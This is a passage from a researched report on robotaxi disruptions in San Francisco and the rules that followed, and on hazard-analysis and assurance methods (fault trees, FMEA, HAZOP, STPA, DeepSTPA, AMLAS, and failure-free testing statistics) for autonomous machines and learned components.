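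Smith was speculating, and he considered other causes, including a loss of wireless communication and cars that rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account of a backlog supports his suspicion about overload. It is unclear whether better sorting would have helped, because the company has not described how it ordered requests that evening. At the March hearing, its representatives mentioned a new triage system for operational problems, which suggests they saw room for improvement.

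Smith also questions whether a car deserves the industry's "level 4" label if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. The label implies that the car can reach a safe condition without a person's help. Whether the label fits depends on what counts as an acceptable fallback state, the condition a system enters when it cannot continue normally.

In an analysis in the Cyprus Mail, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not respond to the blackout by demanding some proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules for remote operations, with backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both would require further permits once a fleet passes a certain size. The queue of requests during the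 blackout supports this proposal, since a fleet twice as large would send twice as many requests in the same blackout unless the staff or the software changed too.

By contrast, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have resolved the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra human check. The 7,000 crossings give this some support. But Waymo has not published how many of them followed a human check, so they don't show how the cars would perform without one at the junctions where their software was least certain.

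Another solution is to put a human driver in each car. Elon Musk wrote that the blackout had not affected Tesla's robotaxis, but Smart Cities Dive noted that those in San Francisco have human drivers on board. The cars therefore did not all depend on one queue for remote help.

### Waymo's reply

Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations at dark traffic lights. An internal alert also warns staff when these requests suddenly increase. In the simple version of the example, a team that reacted after five minutes would face 50 waiting cars instead of 300, and cutting requests back to 60 a minute would prevent the queue.

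One drawback of the blackout map is that it removes some human checks when junctions are unusually chaotic. It also helps only with power cuts. An earthquake or a sudden evacuation could produce a surge of different requests that the map would not reduce.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address. The city disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises to test them, and access to data about stops. At the hearing, Cooper accepted responsibility for the "communication gaps" but could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges. He also would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages to the cars' software. The company also cited its crash statistics, which do not measure blocked streets.

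### Later disruptions

The first large test came on 4 July 2026, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic around the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a Chronicle report that one disabled Waymo left a line of others stuck behind it. Human drivers slowly realised that the line was not moving and drove around it one by one.

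This is the pattern Smith had described, in which one robotaxi holds up the next. Holiday traffic triggered it, so the blackout map could not have prevented it. There is no evidence that the remote staff were overloaded again. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, unplanned road closures. The company said it worked closely with the city's emergency centre that night, so coordination may have improved. According to GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation, San Francisco now uses digital boundaries called geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events.

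The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure on 5 November 2026, and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Similar incidents in the spring had already led the company to pause freeway rides and recall nearly 3,900 vehicles. The DMV's condition for lifting the ban, quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, is that Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions".

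These incidents weaken the case for accepting a company's word that it has fixed a problem. Waymo changed its software and returned to the freeways in July, but within four months its cars were entering construction zones again. The incidents are not evidence against the blackout fix, because they involved no queue of requests.

A flood on 18 November 2026 was a more direct test of whether Waymo now withdraws its cars sooner. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere. This was far less disruption than in the blackout, but Waymo had a forecast to act on, which it would not have before a substation fire or an earthquake.

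### The rules that followed

Some of what the city wanted has become law. AB 1777, a California statute passed in 2024, has required robotaxi companies since 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. It also covers geofences around emergency scenes. Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, and now requires licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In one case, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

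The California Public Utilities Commission has moved more slowly on disaster planning. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September in the rulemaking that received both filings, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It has no section on emergency plans, although the proceeding remains open.

In August the commission's staff had approved Waymo's expansion into more of northern and southern California, after asking the company how it would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency, citing the blackout, had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection outside the scope of the staff's review and referred questions about safe operation on public roads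 to the DMV.

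## Finding the hazards that arise between systems

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm in bad circumstances, such as a driverless machine moving through an area where people work. Engineers look for hazards before they write safety requirements because they can't guard against a danger they haven't thought of. They developed most of their methods for single products, and much of the published experience of applying them to a system of systems comes from one site, an automated gravel quarry that Volvo Construction Equipment studied with Mälardalen University in Sweden.

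### Three older methods and what they miss

Fault tree analysis works backwards from one unwanted event to diagram the combinations of causes that produce it and, where data exist, calculate its probability. For example, a driverless hauler hits a worker if a worker is in the way and the hauler fails to stop, so the engineer joins those two causes with an AND gate. The hauler fails to stop if its brakes or its obstacle detection fails, so the engineer joins those with an OR gate. If the chance of failure is 0.001 for the brakes and 0.002 for obstacle detection, and a worker is in the way one time in a hundred, the chance of a collision is about 0.003 × 0.01, or 3 in 100,000, provided the events are independent.

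Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from component failures to their effects. Engineers list the components in a table, write down how each could fail, and rate how likely and how serious the effects would be. They choose countermeasures for the worst entries and repeat the analysis to check whether the risk has fallen far enough.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, comes from the chemical industry. A team combines guide words such as "more", "late" and "reverse" with system parameters like pressure or speed, and discusses each deviation that makes sense. The team records the deviation, its causes, its consequences and a recommendation in a worksheet.

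According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), traditional methods are meant to predict accidents from isolated component failures, but many safety problems now come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. An FMEA of a single robotaxi might list "no answer from the remote assistant", with the effect that the car stays where it is, which looks safe for one car. The harm in the San Francisco blackout came from hundreds of cars doing this on the same evening, some of them in front of fire engines. HAZOP depends less on component failures, because it also considers deviations such as a late message, which can occur when nothing has failed. But its guide words describe departures from the intended design, and the waiting cars were doing what their designers intended.

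The SUCCESS Project Team (2020), which worked on safety at the quarry, points to another assumption that no longer holds. Engineers may give a conventional machine a lower risk rating if its driver can press an emergency button, but a driverless hauler has nobody on board to press it.

### STPA, worked through at the quarry

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in response to this problem. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or doesn't give one that is needed. The controller may be a program or a person. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also counts training, human oversight and government regulation as controllers.

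At the quarry, a fleet of eight battery-powered haulers carries crushed rock along fixed tracks from a movable crusher to a stationary one. People drive the excavator and wheel loader that work alongside the haulers. A server called Fleet Control sends each hauler its missions, and a site operator watches from a control room. A remote operator can also take over a single hauler, for instance to start it in the morning or remove it for repair. Volvo's engineers applied STPA to this handover of control in *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems* (2019), which the SUCCESS Project Team reprinted in its final report.

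STPA has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, which here were injury or death and damage to equipment. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- A hauler does not keep a safe distance from people.
- A hauler enters a dangerous area.
- A hauler squeezes somebody who is close to it.
- The machinery cannot slow down, stop or stay still when it needs to.

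The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and the information they get back. The remote operator sends "Request Control" to Fleet Control, which grants or rejects the request. If the request is granted, Fleet Control sends "Approve Checkout" to the hauler, which then obeys the remote control. A later message, "Take Control Back", returns the hauler to Fleet Control.

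In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The published analysis of "Approve Checkout" reads as follows.

| How the action could go wrong | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Control does not send it | The hauler does not switch to remote control | Not hazardous |
| Fleet Control sends it during normal operation, when nobody intended it | The hauler switches to remote mode and may move with no controller connected | Unsafe; could lead to all four hazards |
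| It comes too early, too late or out of order | No entry | No entry |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | No entry | No entry |

The blank in the last row is reasonable because a single message has no duration. The blank above it matters more because the same engineers later found problems with the timing of the handover.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems, lists five parts of a complete description of an unsafe control action: the controller, the action, the way in which it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. In this case, Fleet Control sends "Approve Checkout" to a hauler in normal operation while no remote control is connected, and the hauler may then enter an area where people are working. Engineers can turn this into a safety constraint: Fleet Control must not send "Approve Checkout" unless a remote control is connected and its operator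 has asked for that hauler.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could happen. The Volvo engineers gave two causes, a fault in Fleet Control's software and a transmission error. An analyst could add a third, in which a remote operator selects the wrong hauler from a list. An FMEA of the components would probably not include that scenario, because every machine works as specified.

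The engineers found 15 unsafe control actions in a first brainstorming session. This was for a simplified diagram of one handover with one hauler.

### Why the Volvo engineers found STPA inadequate

The quarry research began with the methods that Volvo's industry already used. In *Analyzing Hazards in System-of-Systems* (2017), Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat described how manufacturers assess the risks of single machines and proposed HISoS, a structured process for machines that work together. In 2018 they applied STPA to the quarry in *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?*, which reports "certain inadequacies" and calls for better techniques.

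The amount of work was part of the problem. *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS* (2018) reports that neither FMEA nor STPA could be completed at the quarry because of the site's complexity. Putting every item from the engineering blueprints into the control structure made the diagram unmanageable. The diagram also left out signals that don't appear in blueprints, such as a manager waving a hand.

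They responded with three rules. The diagram shows each constituent system as a single box, without its internals. The analysts write use cases for each constituent and examine only the signals in those use cases. They also check for signals that change at the same time. With these rules, they saw signs of trouble when two people or systems tried to change the state of the same machine.

The third rule addresses their main technical objection, which is that STPA examines one control action at a time and can therefore miss harm that requires a combination of actions. Checking every pair of actions would take far more work. With 20 control actions and four ways for each to be unsafe, analysts have 80 entries to consider. Those 20 actions form 190 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 3,040 entries.

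The 2019 paper uses simulation instead. It models the hauler, the remote control and Fleet Control as connected Petri nets, diagrams in which markers move between circles that stand for states, and runs them with different communication delays. In some runs, the simulation deadlocked with the hauler in automatic and remote mode at once. A real hauler can't be in both, but the result led to the identification of a sequence that could happen. A remote operator hands a hauler back by mistake and immediately asks for it again. Fleet Control may already have sent the order to return to automatic mode, so there are now two conflicting orders. Depending on how the hauler handles them, it may end up in a mode that doesn't match Fleet Control's record.

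Each message in that sequence is correct on its own, which supports the case for adding states to the analysis. It is weaker evidence that STPA could not have found the problem. The method's third question covers commands that arrive out of order, and the published table contains no answer to it for "Approve Checkout". A controller's picture of the process it controls is also a basic concept in STPA. An analyst who considered how Fleet Control's record could be wrong might have reached the same scenario without a simulation, though the method does not guarantee it.

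Simulation has its own difficulties. The connected net had to be adjusted until the normal workflow ran properly, and the paper acknowledges that this could introduce errors. It also models only one hauler. If there are eight haulers, each with two possible modes, and Fleet Control records the mode of each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations of modes and records. All the records are correct in only 2⁸ = 256 of them.

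The SUCCESS Project Team later compared the STPA findings from the quarry with a hazard classification from a 2007 master's thesis by P. J. Redmond.

| Type of hazard | Example at a quarry | Does STPA find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A hauler receives a wrong command | Yes |
| Interoperability | Sender and receiver understand a message differently | Only if the analysts add a guide word for it |
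| Resource | Too many haulers need the same charging station | Not directly |
| Proximity | A hauler passes close to a loader with which it exchanges no messages | Not directly |
| Reconfiguration | The site manager adds haulers or moves a loading point | To a limited extent |

The team reached these verdicts, but the examples are only illustrative. The verdicts follow from the diagram, which has arrows for messages and commands but doesn't show where machines are, what they share or how the site will look next week. The gap in the second row is serious for AI components because their outputs are hard to define exactly.

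### SafeSoS, and HAZOP combined with fault trees

By 2020 the Volvo and Mälardalen researchers were concentrating on the information that an analysis needs before it starts. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, set out a process called SafeSoS, which describes the site at three levels:

- The macro level covers the whole site: its boundary, its use cases, the weather, and everyone who might be there, including visitors and rescue crews who know nothing about the haulers.
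- The meso level covers the interactions, such as which systems exchange which messages and how one system's state depends on another's.
- The micro level covers a single constituent, but only the details that matter to the others, such as how a hauler carries out an emergency stop.

The analysts then apply HAZOP's guide words at each level, and the same word can identify different hazards at different levels. "Late" may mean at the macro level that the site operator is slow to notice an intruder, and at the meso level that a hauler's position data arrives late. "More" can mean more machines are at work than when the day began. The paper adds the word "incorrect" for a mission that arrives on time and at the right length but has the wrong contents.

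The researchers report that working through use cases with designers and safety engineers revealed many risks they might otherwise have overlooked, including some in the remote takeover. They don't say how many. A 2022 journal version, *A Structured Safety Analysis Process for Systems-of-Systems (SafeSoS)*, names five methods applied to the industrial system, including fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP but not STPA.

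Another group at Mälardalen had already applied the older methods to the quarry. In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA* (2019), Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat divided it into eight systems and used HAZOP to find deviations in the messages between the systems and in each system's own equipment. They then built fault trees to trace how the deviations could lead to human injury, machine damage or a failed mission.

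The published extract lists 18 deviations but doesn't give the total. Six concern communication. In one, the wheel loader's position reaches a hauler late, and the hauler fails to keep a safe distance. In another, a mission goes to the wrong hauler. The other 12 concern equipment, mostly sensors. For example, a camera can't detect an obstacle in poor light. The earlier STPA work had not examined the weather, failures inside the machines or the causes of lost messages, so the combination widened the search.

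The combination also led the researchers back to failures, because they conclude from the fault trees that all three kinds of mishap result from a failure in communication or in one or more subsystem components. That hardly accounts for the double handover, in which every message arrives and every component works. The researchers single out communication failure as the most vulnerable event, but they publish no probabilities for the trees. Some of the remedies also look weak. When a hauler receives the wrong mission because somebody gave the wrong command, the remedy listed in the worksheet is an efficient networking protocol, which would not correct the command.

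HAZOP was more convincing when the project applied it to changes at the site. For example, if the manager adds too many haulers, the machines may be unable to keep their safe distance of 20 metres. If a technician replaces a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, with one of a different range, the hauler may no longer detect what it used to. The published extract lists seven such deviations. STPA's diagram largely leaves out these reconfiguration hazards, but HAZOP's guide words help only after somebody has thought of the change.

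For the quarry, the published STPA results cover one handover and the HAZOP results cover eight systems, so the counts can't show whether HAZOP finds more than STPA or which method is better.

### Results from other sites

Engineers elsewhere have been more satisfied with STPA. In *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016) analysed the module that let their university's vehicles exchange messages with other teams' vehicles in a competition. One unsafe control action they identified was the module switching on adaptive cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. The analysis exposed flaws in the design while the team was still working on it, and the developers corrected many of them immediately.

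In *Assessing an automated mining operation with STPA*, Berger, Tiusanen and Malm (2024) studied three automated drill rigs and the station from which an operator controls them. They analysed a daily routine in which a maintenance worker walks up to a rig, works on it and leaves. Many of their loss scenarios involved the worker and the remote operator misunderstanding each other or the rig's operating mode. The proposed changes included a clearer display of the mode and a better view of the site.

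| Study | What it analysed | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Oscarsson and colleagues, STPA | The cooperative driving module | 7 hazards, 98 unsafe control actions |
| Volvo and Mälardalen (2019), STPA | One handover at the quarry | 4 hazards, 15 unsafe control actions |
| Ul Muram and colleagues, HAZOP | Eight systems at the quarry | 18 deviations, as an extract |
| Berger and colleagues, STPA | Daily maintenance of drill rigs | 6 control actions, 15 of them or their variants unsafe, over 40 loss scenarios |

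These figures depend at least as much on how finely the analysts divided the system as on how dangerous it was. None of the studies followed its site long enough to compare the list with the accidents and near misses that later happened.

Oscarsson and colleagues also tried to rank their results on the scale that carmakers use, which combines severity, exposure and the driver's ability to intervene. Almost every constraint received the highest grade, because the vehicle was meant to drive without intervention and had no backup. A ranking with so many ties gives engineers little help in deciding what to fix first.

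### Learned components and human teams

The quarry studies treat a camera or a lidar as equipment that either works or fails, for example because of a dirty lens. An AI component can give a wrong answer even when the lens is clean, because of how its developers trained it. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components and found that nearly all examine only the system in operation, while two also model its development. None analyses the network's internal workings, and every diagram shows the network as a single box.

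Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops in both places. The developers become controllers, and their decisions about data, training and evaluation become control actions that can be unsafe. The network's layers also get boxes of their own. Qi and colleagues tried this on an emergency braking system that learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries actions in simulation and receives a reward for good ones. Ordinary STPA can identify the unsafe action "the component does not provide the correct braking signal". DeepSTPA traced it back to causes such as these:

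- A developer designs an incomplete reward, so the system never learns some of its secondary goals.
- A developer chooses wrong settings for the training run.
- One of the network's layers summarises the image too coarsely and loses information that the later layers need.

The first two are useful because they give engineers something to check before the vehicle is on the road. The third is less convincing as a hazard analysis, because a layer's settings affect everything the network does, and engineers usually discover whether they are adequate by testing the whole network. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA and higher in time, cost and difficulty. However, they made these ratings themselves and publish no count of additional hazards, and a method that adds boxes to the diagram will nearly always produce more entries.

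DeepSTPA calls for detail that the quarry analysis had to leave out. Baumgart and his colleagues could manage that analysis only by representing each constituent system as a single box, while DeepSTPA examines what is inside the box and adds the developers' work. A company can do that for its own network, but rarely for one inside somebody else's machine. Other work, such as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), extends STPA to the most capable general-purpose models.

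*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a related method, distinct from STPA, for teams of people and autonomous systems. The analyst draws the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes, orients, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds. The analyst then examines every point where information crosses from one loop to the other, considering the accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness of the machine's output, and whether the person will use that output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

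Their example is an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. Small changes in the data make the recommendation change frequently, and the controller can't understand it in time. After a few such experiences, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations or accept them without understanding them. Either can happen even if every recommendation is correct. An analyst using STPA's four questions would find a late recommendation more readily than one that keeps changing, so the two methods could complement each other. The authors have not reported using their method on a real system.

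### Limits, and the case for starting simply

Every method so far needs someone who can describe the system. The quarry was a favourable case because it was a directed system of systems and the engineers had the blueprints. Jakob Axelsson of Mälardalen University explains in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory* (2020) that safety and security are particularly hard to achieve when independent constituents share responsibility for them. Oscarsson and colleagues, for example, analysed their own module in detail but included the other teams' vehicles only through the messages those vehicles sent. In a collaborative system of systems, the control structure may be mostly empty. Two robotaxi companies send each other no commands, yet their cars can block the same junction.

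Even a good hazard analysis goes out of date when the system changes. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, a thesis on systems that join and leave during operation, observes that existing approaches assume a complete specification and a fixed configuration before the assessment begins. The SUCCESS team found in practice that, after a reconfiguration, analysts have to revisit the whole control structure and repeat the search for unsafe control actions. Software updates can also make an analysis outdated, and Baumgart and colleagues note that there is rarely a defined limit on how much an update may change a product's behaviour. Each retraining of an AI component raises the same problem.

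Analysts also cannot show that they have found every hazard. According to Qi and colleagues, the four categories of unsafe control action are complete, so a team can show that it has checked each control action against all four. But it has no similar way to show that it has considered every context or, in the last step, every cause. Oscarsson and colleagues describe that step as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of another cause, so its completeness depended on the participants' expertise and imagination. The SUCCESS team found more hazards when it simulated the quarry, so its first lists were incomplete.

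Defenders of STPA reply that analysts can begin without every owner's design. They can start with an abstract control structure of a few boxes and arrows, find the unsafe control actions at that level, and add detail where it matters. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a guide that uses the quarry as its example, describes the method as iterative in this way. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) adds that starting early lets the results shape the design, which reduces the need for later repairs. Berger and colleagues found STPA useful for discussions during conceptual design.

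This is a good answer to the problem of missing blueprints. The quarry engineers' rule of one box per constituent is an abstract control structure, and they adopted it because they could not manage the detailed one. An abstract structure also suits systems with independent owners, because an analyst who knows only that a car may wait for a remote assistant can still ask what happens if the answer comes too late, and why it might. Waymo ran both the San Francisco robotaxis and their remote assistance, so these questions could have led it to anticipate a power cut and a queue of requests.

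The reply works less well against the other two limits. An abstract diagram needs fewer revisions when a machine joins or a supplier retrains a network, but it can also hide the change that matters. The York guide acknowledges that each layer of detail adds to the work of finding unsafe control actions, but some hazards appear only in the detail. The quarry's double handover, for example, depends on message delays and on the mode each system has on record, and a diagram with one box per system shows neither.

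## Setting requirements for an AI component and gathering evidence that it meets them

A hazard analysis produces a list of things that must not happen. Before developers can train and test an AI component against that list, engineers have to work out how often the component may be wrong and under what conditions. They start with the rate of harm that people will tolerate from the whole system and divide it among the parts.

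### From a tolerable rate of harm to an error rate

The first figure is a social judgement, and industries reach it in different ways. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes several. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The British principle is that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets engineers weigh the cost of reducing it further. For systems with AI, Dong and colleagues favour comparing the system with the average performance of people doing the same job.

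Suppose ten driverless haulers work in a quarry, and its owner and regulator will tolerate one collision with a person per million hours of operation. With invented figures, the calculation could go like this:

1. Each hauler's share is one collision in ten million hours.
2. The hazard is that a hauler fails to stop for a person in its path. If somebody steps into a given hauler's path once in 1,000 hours, it may fail to stop in one of every 10,000 such encounters.
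3. Stopping needs two functions, detection and braking. If each gets half of the allowance, detection may fail once in 20,000 encounters.
4. A simple proximity sensor catches 99 of every 100 people that the camera network misses. The network itself may then miss one person in 200.

The requirement must also specify its conditions, such as a person within 20 metres, in any posture, by day or under the site's lamps. The last step assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If the same dust cloud blinds both, the second sensor adds nothing and the network's allowance goes back to one in 20,000.

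When a service needs every constituent to work, each constituent must meet a much stricter target than the service itself. If twenty constituents fail independently and each works with probability 0.999, the service works with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98, so it fails about one time in 50. For the service to reach 0.999, each constituent would need about 0.99995. The owner of a directed system of systems can demand that figure. In a collaborative one, an engineer usually has to accept the other owners' figures, and if 19 constituents stay at 0.999, even a perfect twentieth leaves the service at about 0.981.

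Dong and colleagues tried the full process on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. They used HAZOP to find deviations, linked causes to consequences in chains of events, and joined the chains into a fault tree. In one chain, the network misclassifies an object, the vehicle navigates erratically and it comes too close to the equipment. They could not complete the calculation, and they set no figure for the top of the tree. They suggest human divers and remote operators as the benchmark but warn that data on their performance may be lacking.

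Developers then need to express the requirement in terms they can measure on a network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the network, this means it must detect whether anyone is there with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locate them within 5 pixels of their true position, across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

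They do not derive the 0.93 from a rate of harm, and it looks low beside one miss in 200. But a camera delivers many frames, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest accepting the majority result from several in a row. If the network misses a person in 7 per cent of frames and the errors are independent, a majority of five frames is wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Errors in consecutive frames are seldom independent, because a person who is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, and at worst five frames are no better than one. The engineers therefore have to measure errors per encounter as well as per frame.

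### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York created AMLAS, a process that runs alongside the development of a learned component. Each stage produces documents, data and a written argument that becomes part of the assurance case.

| Stage | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component | Safety requirements for the component, independent of any technology |
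| 2. Requirements | Translates them into measurable performance and robustness | Requirements for the model, and results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements with a justification, three separate datasets, a log of decisions and validation results |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
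| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not seen, or proves properties of it | Verification results and a log of how they were obtained |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the real system and tests the combination | A log of expected wrong outputs and integration test results |

Of all the stages, the third deals most with matters that older software standards did not need to cover. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To check completeness, Hawkins and colleagues take a network that recognises 43 road signs and divide its conditions into seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. With the 43 signs, that makes 16,856 combinations, and the team must justify any that are missing from the data. As an example of imbalance, they cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent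 of the training data came from men.

The verification data stay hidden from the developers, because a developer who knows which images a model fails on can train it to handle those images without fixing the general weakness. If the model fails verification, the team may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirements.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes the safety requirements from the first stage are correct. It also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and reward, using a delivery vehicle as its example. In the adapted version, the third and fourth stages may overlap because the reward influences which situations the vehicle explores, and therefore which data it learns from. The paper leaves a trial with a physical robot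 to future work.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers have applied AMLAS to several real problems, including wildfire detection from a satellite, advice on treating sepsis, and emergency braking to avoid hitting pedestrians. The braking project is the best evidence that others can follow the process, because none of AMLAS's developers took part. McDermid and colleagues, several of whom helped to write AMLAS, acknowledge that their approach is "not precise about the level of evidence needed". Two teams could therefore complete all six stages but do very different amounts of testing.

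Ordinary practice is much looser. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries. Project leaders and data scientists did most of the work on requirements, most often recording them in interactive notebooks, which mix code with comments. Many models in service had no monitoring. The survey was not limited to safety-critical products, but it suggests what habits developers may bring to them.

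### Where the conventional process breaks down

Engineers often draw the conventional development process as a V. Down the left side, they write requirements for the whole system and then for each part. At the bottom they build the parts, and up the right side they check first the parts and then the whole against those requirements. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that this V-model has to change for learned components, and finds difficulties both in writing requirements for them and in checking that they meet those requirements.

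On the left side, the training examples that stand in for a written specification are always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on the network giving an input between two examples an output between their labels, which some learning algorithms do not do reliably. Engineers can still specify how much data they need and how it must vary, for instance in the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. They can estimate how much more to collect by plotting accuracy against the amount of training data.

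New kinds of object will also appear inside the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. The National Academies therefore want each learned component to have a detector for novel inputs. Developers struggle to specify one because once they have examples of a novel object, they usually train the network on them, so the object is no longer novel. A second detector has to recognise when the system leaves its operational design domain. If it relies on a camera and another neural network to detect fog or darkness, it will make mistakes too.

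On the right side, formal proof does not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on tests, and a network can pass a test for the wrong reason. One network that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing the background and seeing whether the answer changes. They have no comparable check for the novelty detector. Its measured error rate is valid only if the novel objects in the test resemble those the system will meet later, which nobody can establish before deployment.

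Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in dangerous conditions, because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Suppose 1 per cent of the haulers' encounters with people happen on wet nights. A network that misses 30 per cent of people on wet nights and 0.1 per cent at other times misses about 0.4 per cent overall. It meets the requirement of one in 200 but is still unfit to work on wet nights.

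The National Academies propose listing the scenarios that the system will face and setting an accuracy target for each. A separate team writes its own data requirements for verification and collects its own data. This would expose the problem with wet nights if somebody had listed them as a scenario. The list is meant to be exhaustive, which is plausible for a warehouse but hard to achieve where new situations keep arising. The National Academies accept that roads are much less predictable, and they add an outer loop in which engineers collect novel cases from operation and retrain the component. The loop is sensible, but each pass produces a new component that has had little testing.

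### What a record without failures can prove

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value for which this chance is 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

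The camera network in the quarry is allowed to miss at most one person in 200, so it needs 600 independent encounters without a miss. The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show directly that a hauler causes no more than one collision in ten million hours, the owner would need 30 million hours without a collision. A thousand haulers running day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours. If one collision occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n* and the required total to about 47 million hours.

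The requirement on the component looks far easier to test because the allocation already assumes how often people step into a hauler's path, how many of them the proximity sensor detects, and that the two sensors fail independently. The owner needs separate evidence for each assumption, and if one is wrong, 600 successful encounters do not show that the quarry is safe.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that operational testing alone cannot feasibly provide convincing evidence of such low failure rates. It proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor combines the test record with earlier evidence about the design. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports, for example 90 per cent confidence that the component meets its target, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that statement.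 The method reduces the testing needed, but for extreme targets the earlier evidence must justify very strong confidence before testing begins. Such evidence is hard to find for a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret.

The 3/*n* rule also depends heavily on the trials being independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a safety system for a nuclear power plant and finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software whose failure rate is too high can still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. If the quarry's 600 encounters involved the same five colleagues on two sunny afternoons, they would provide much less evidence than 600 independent trials.

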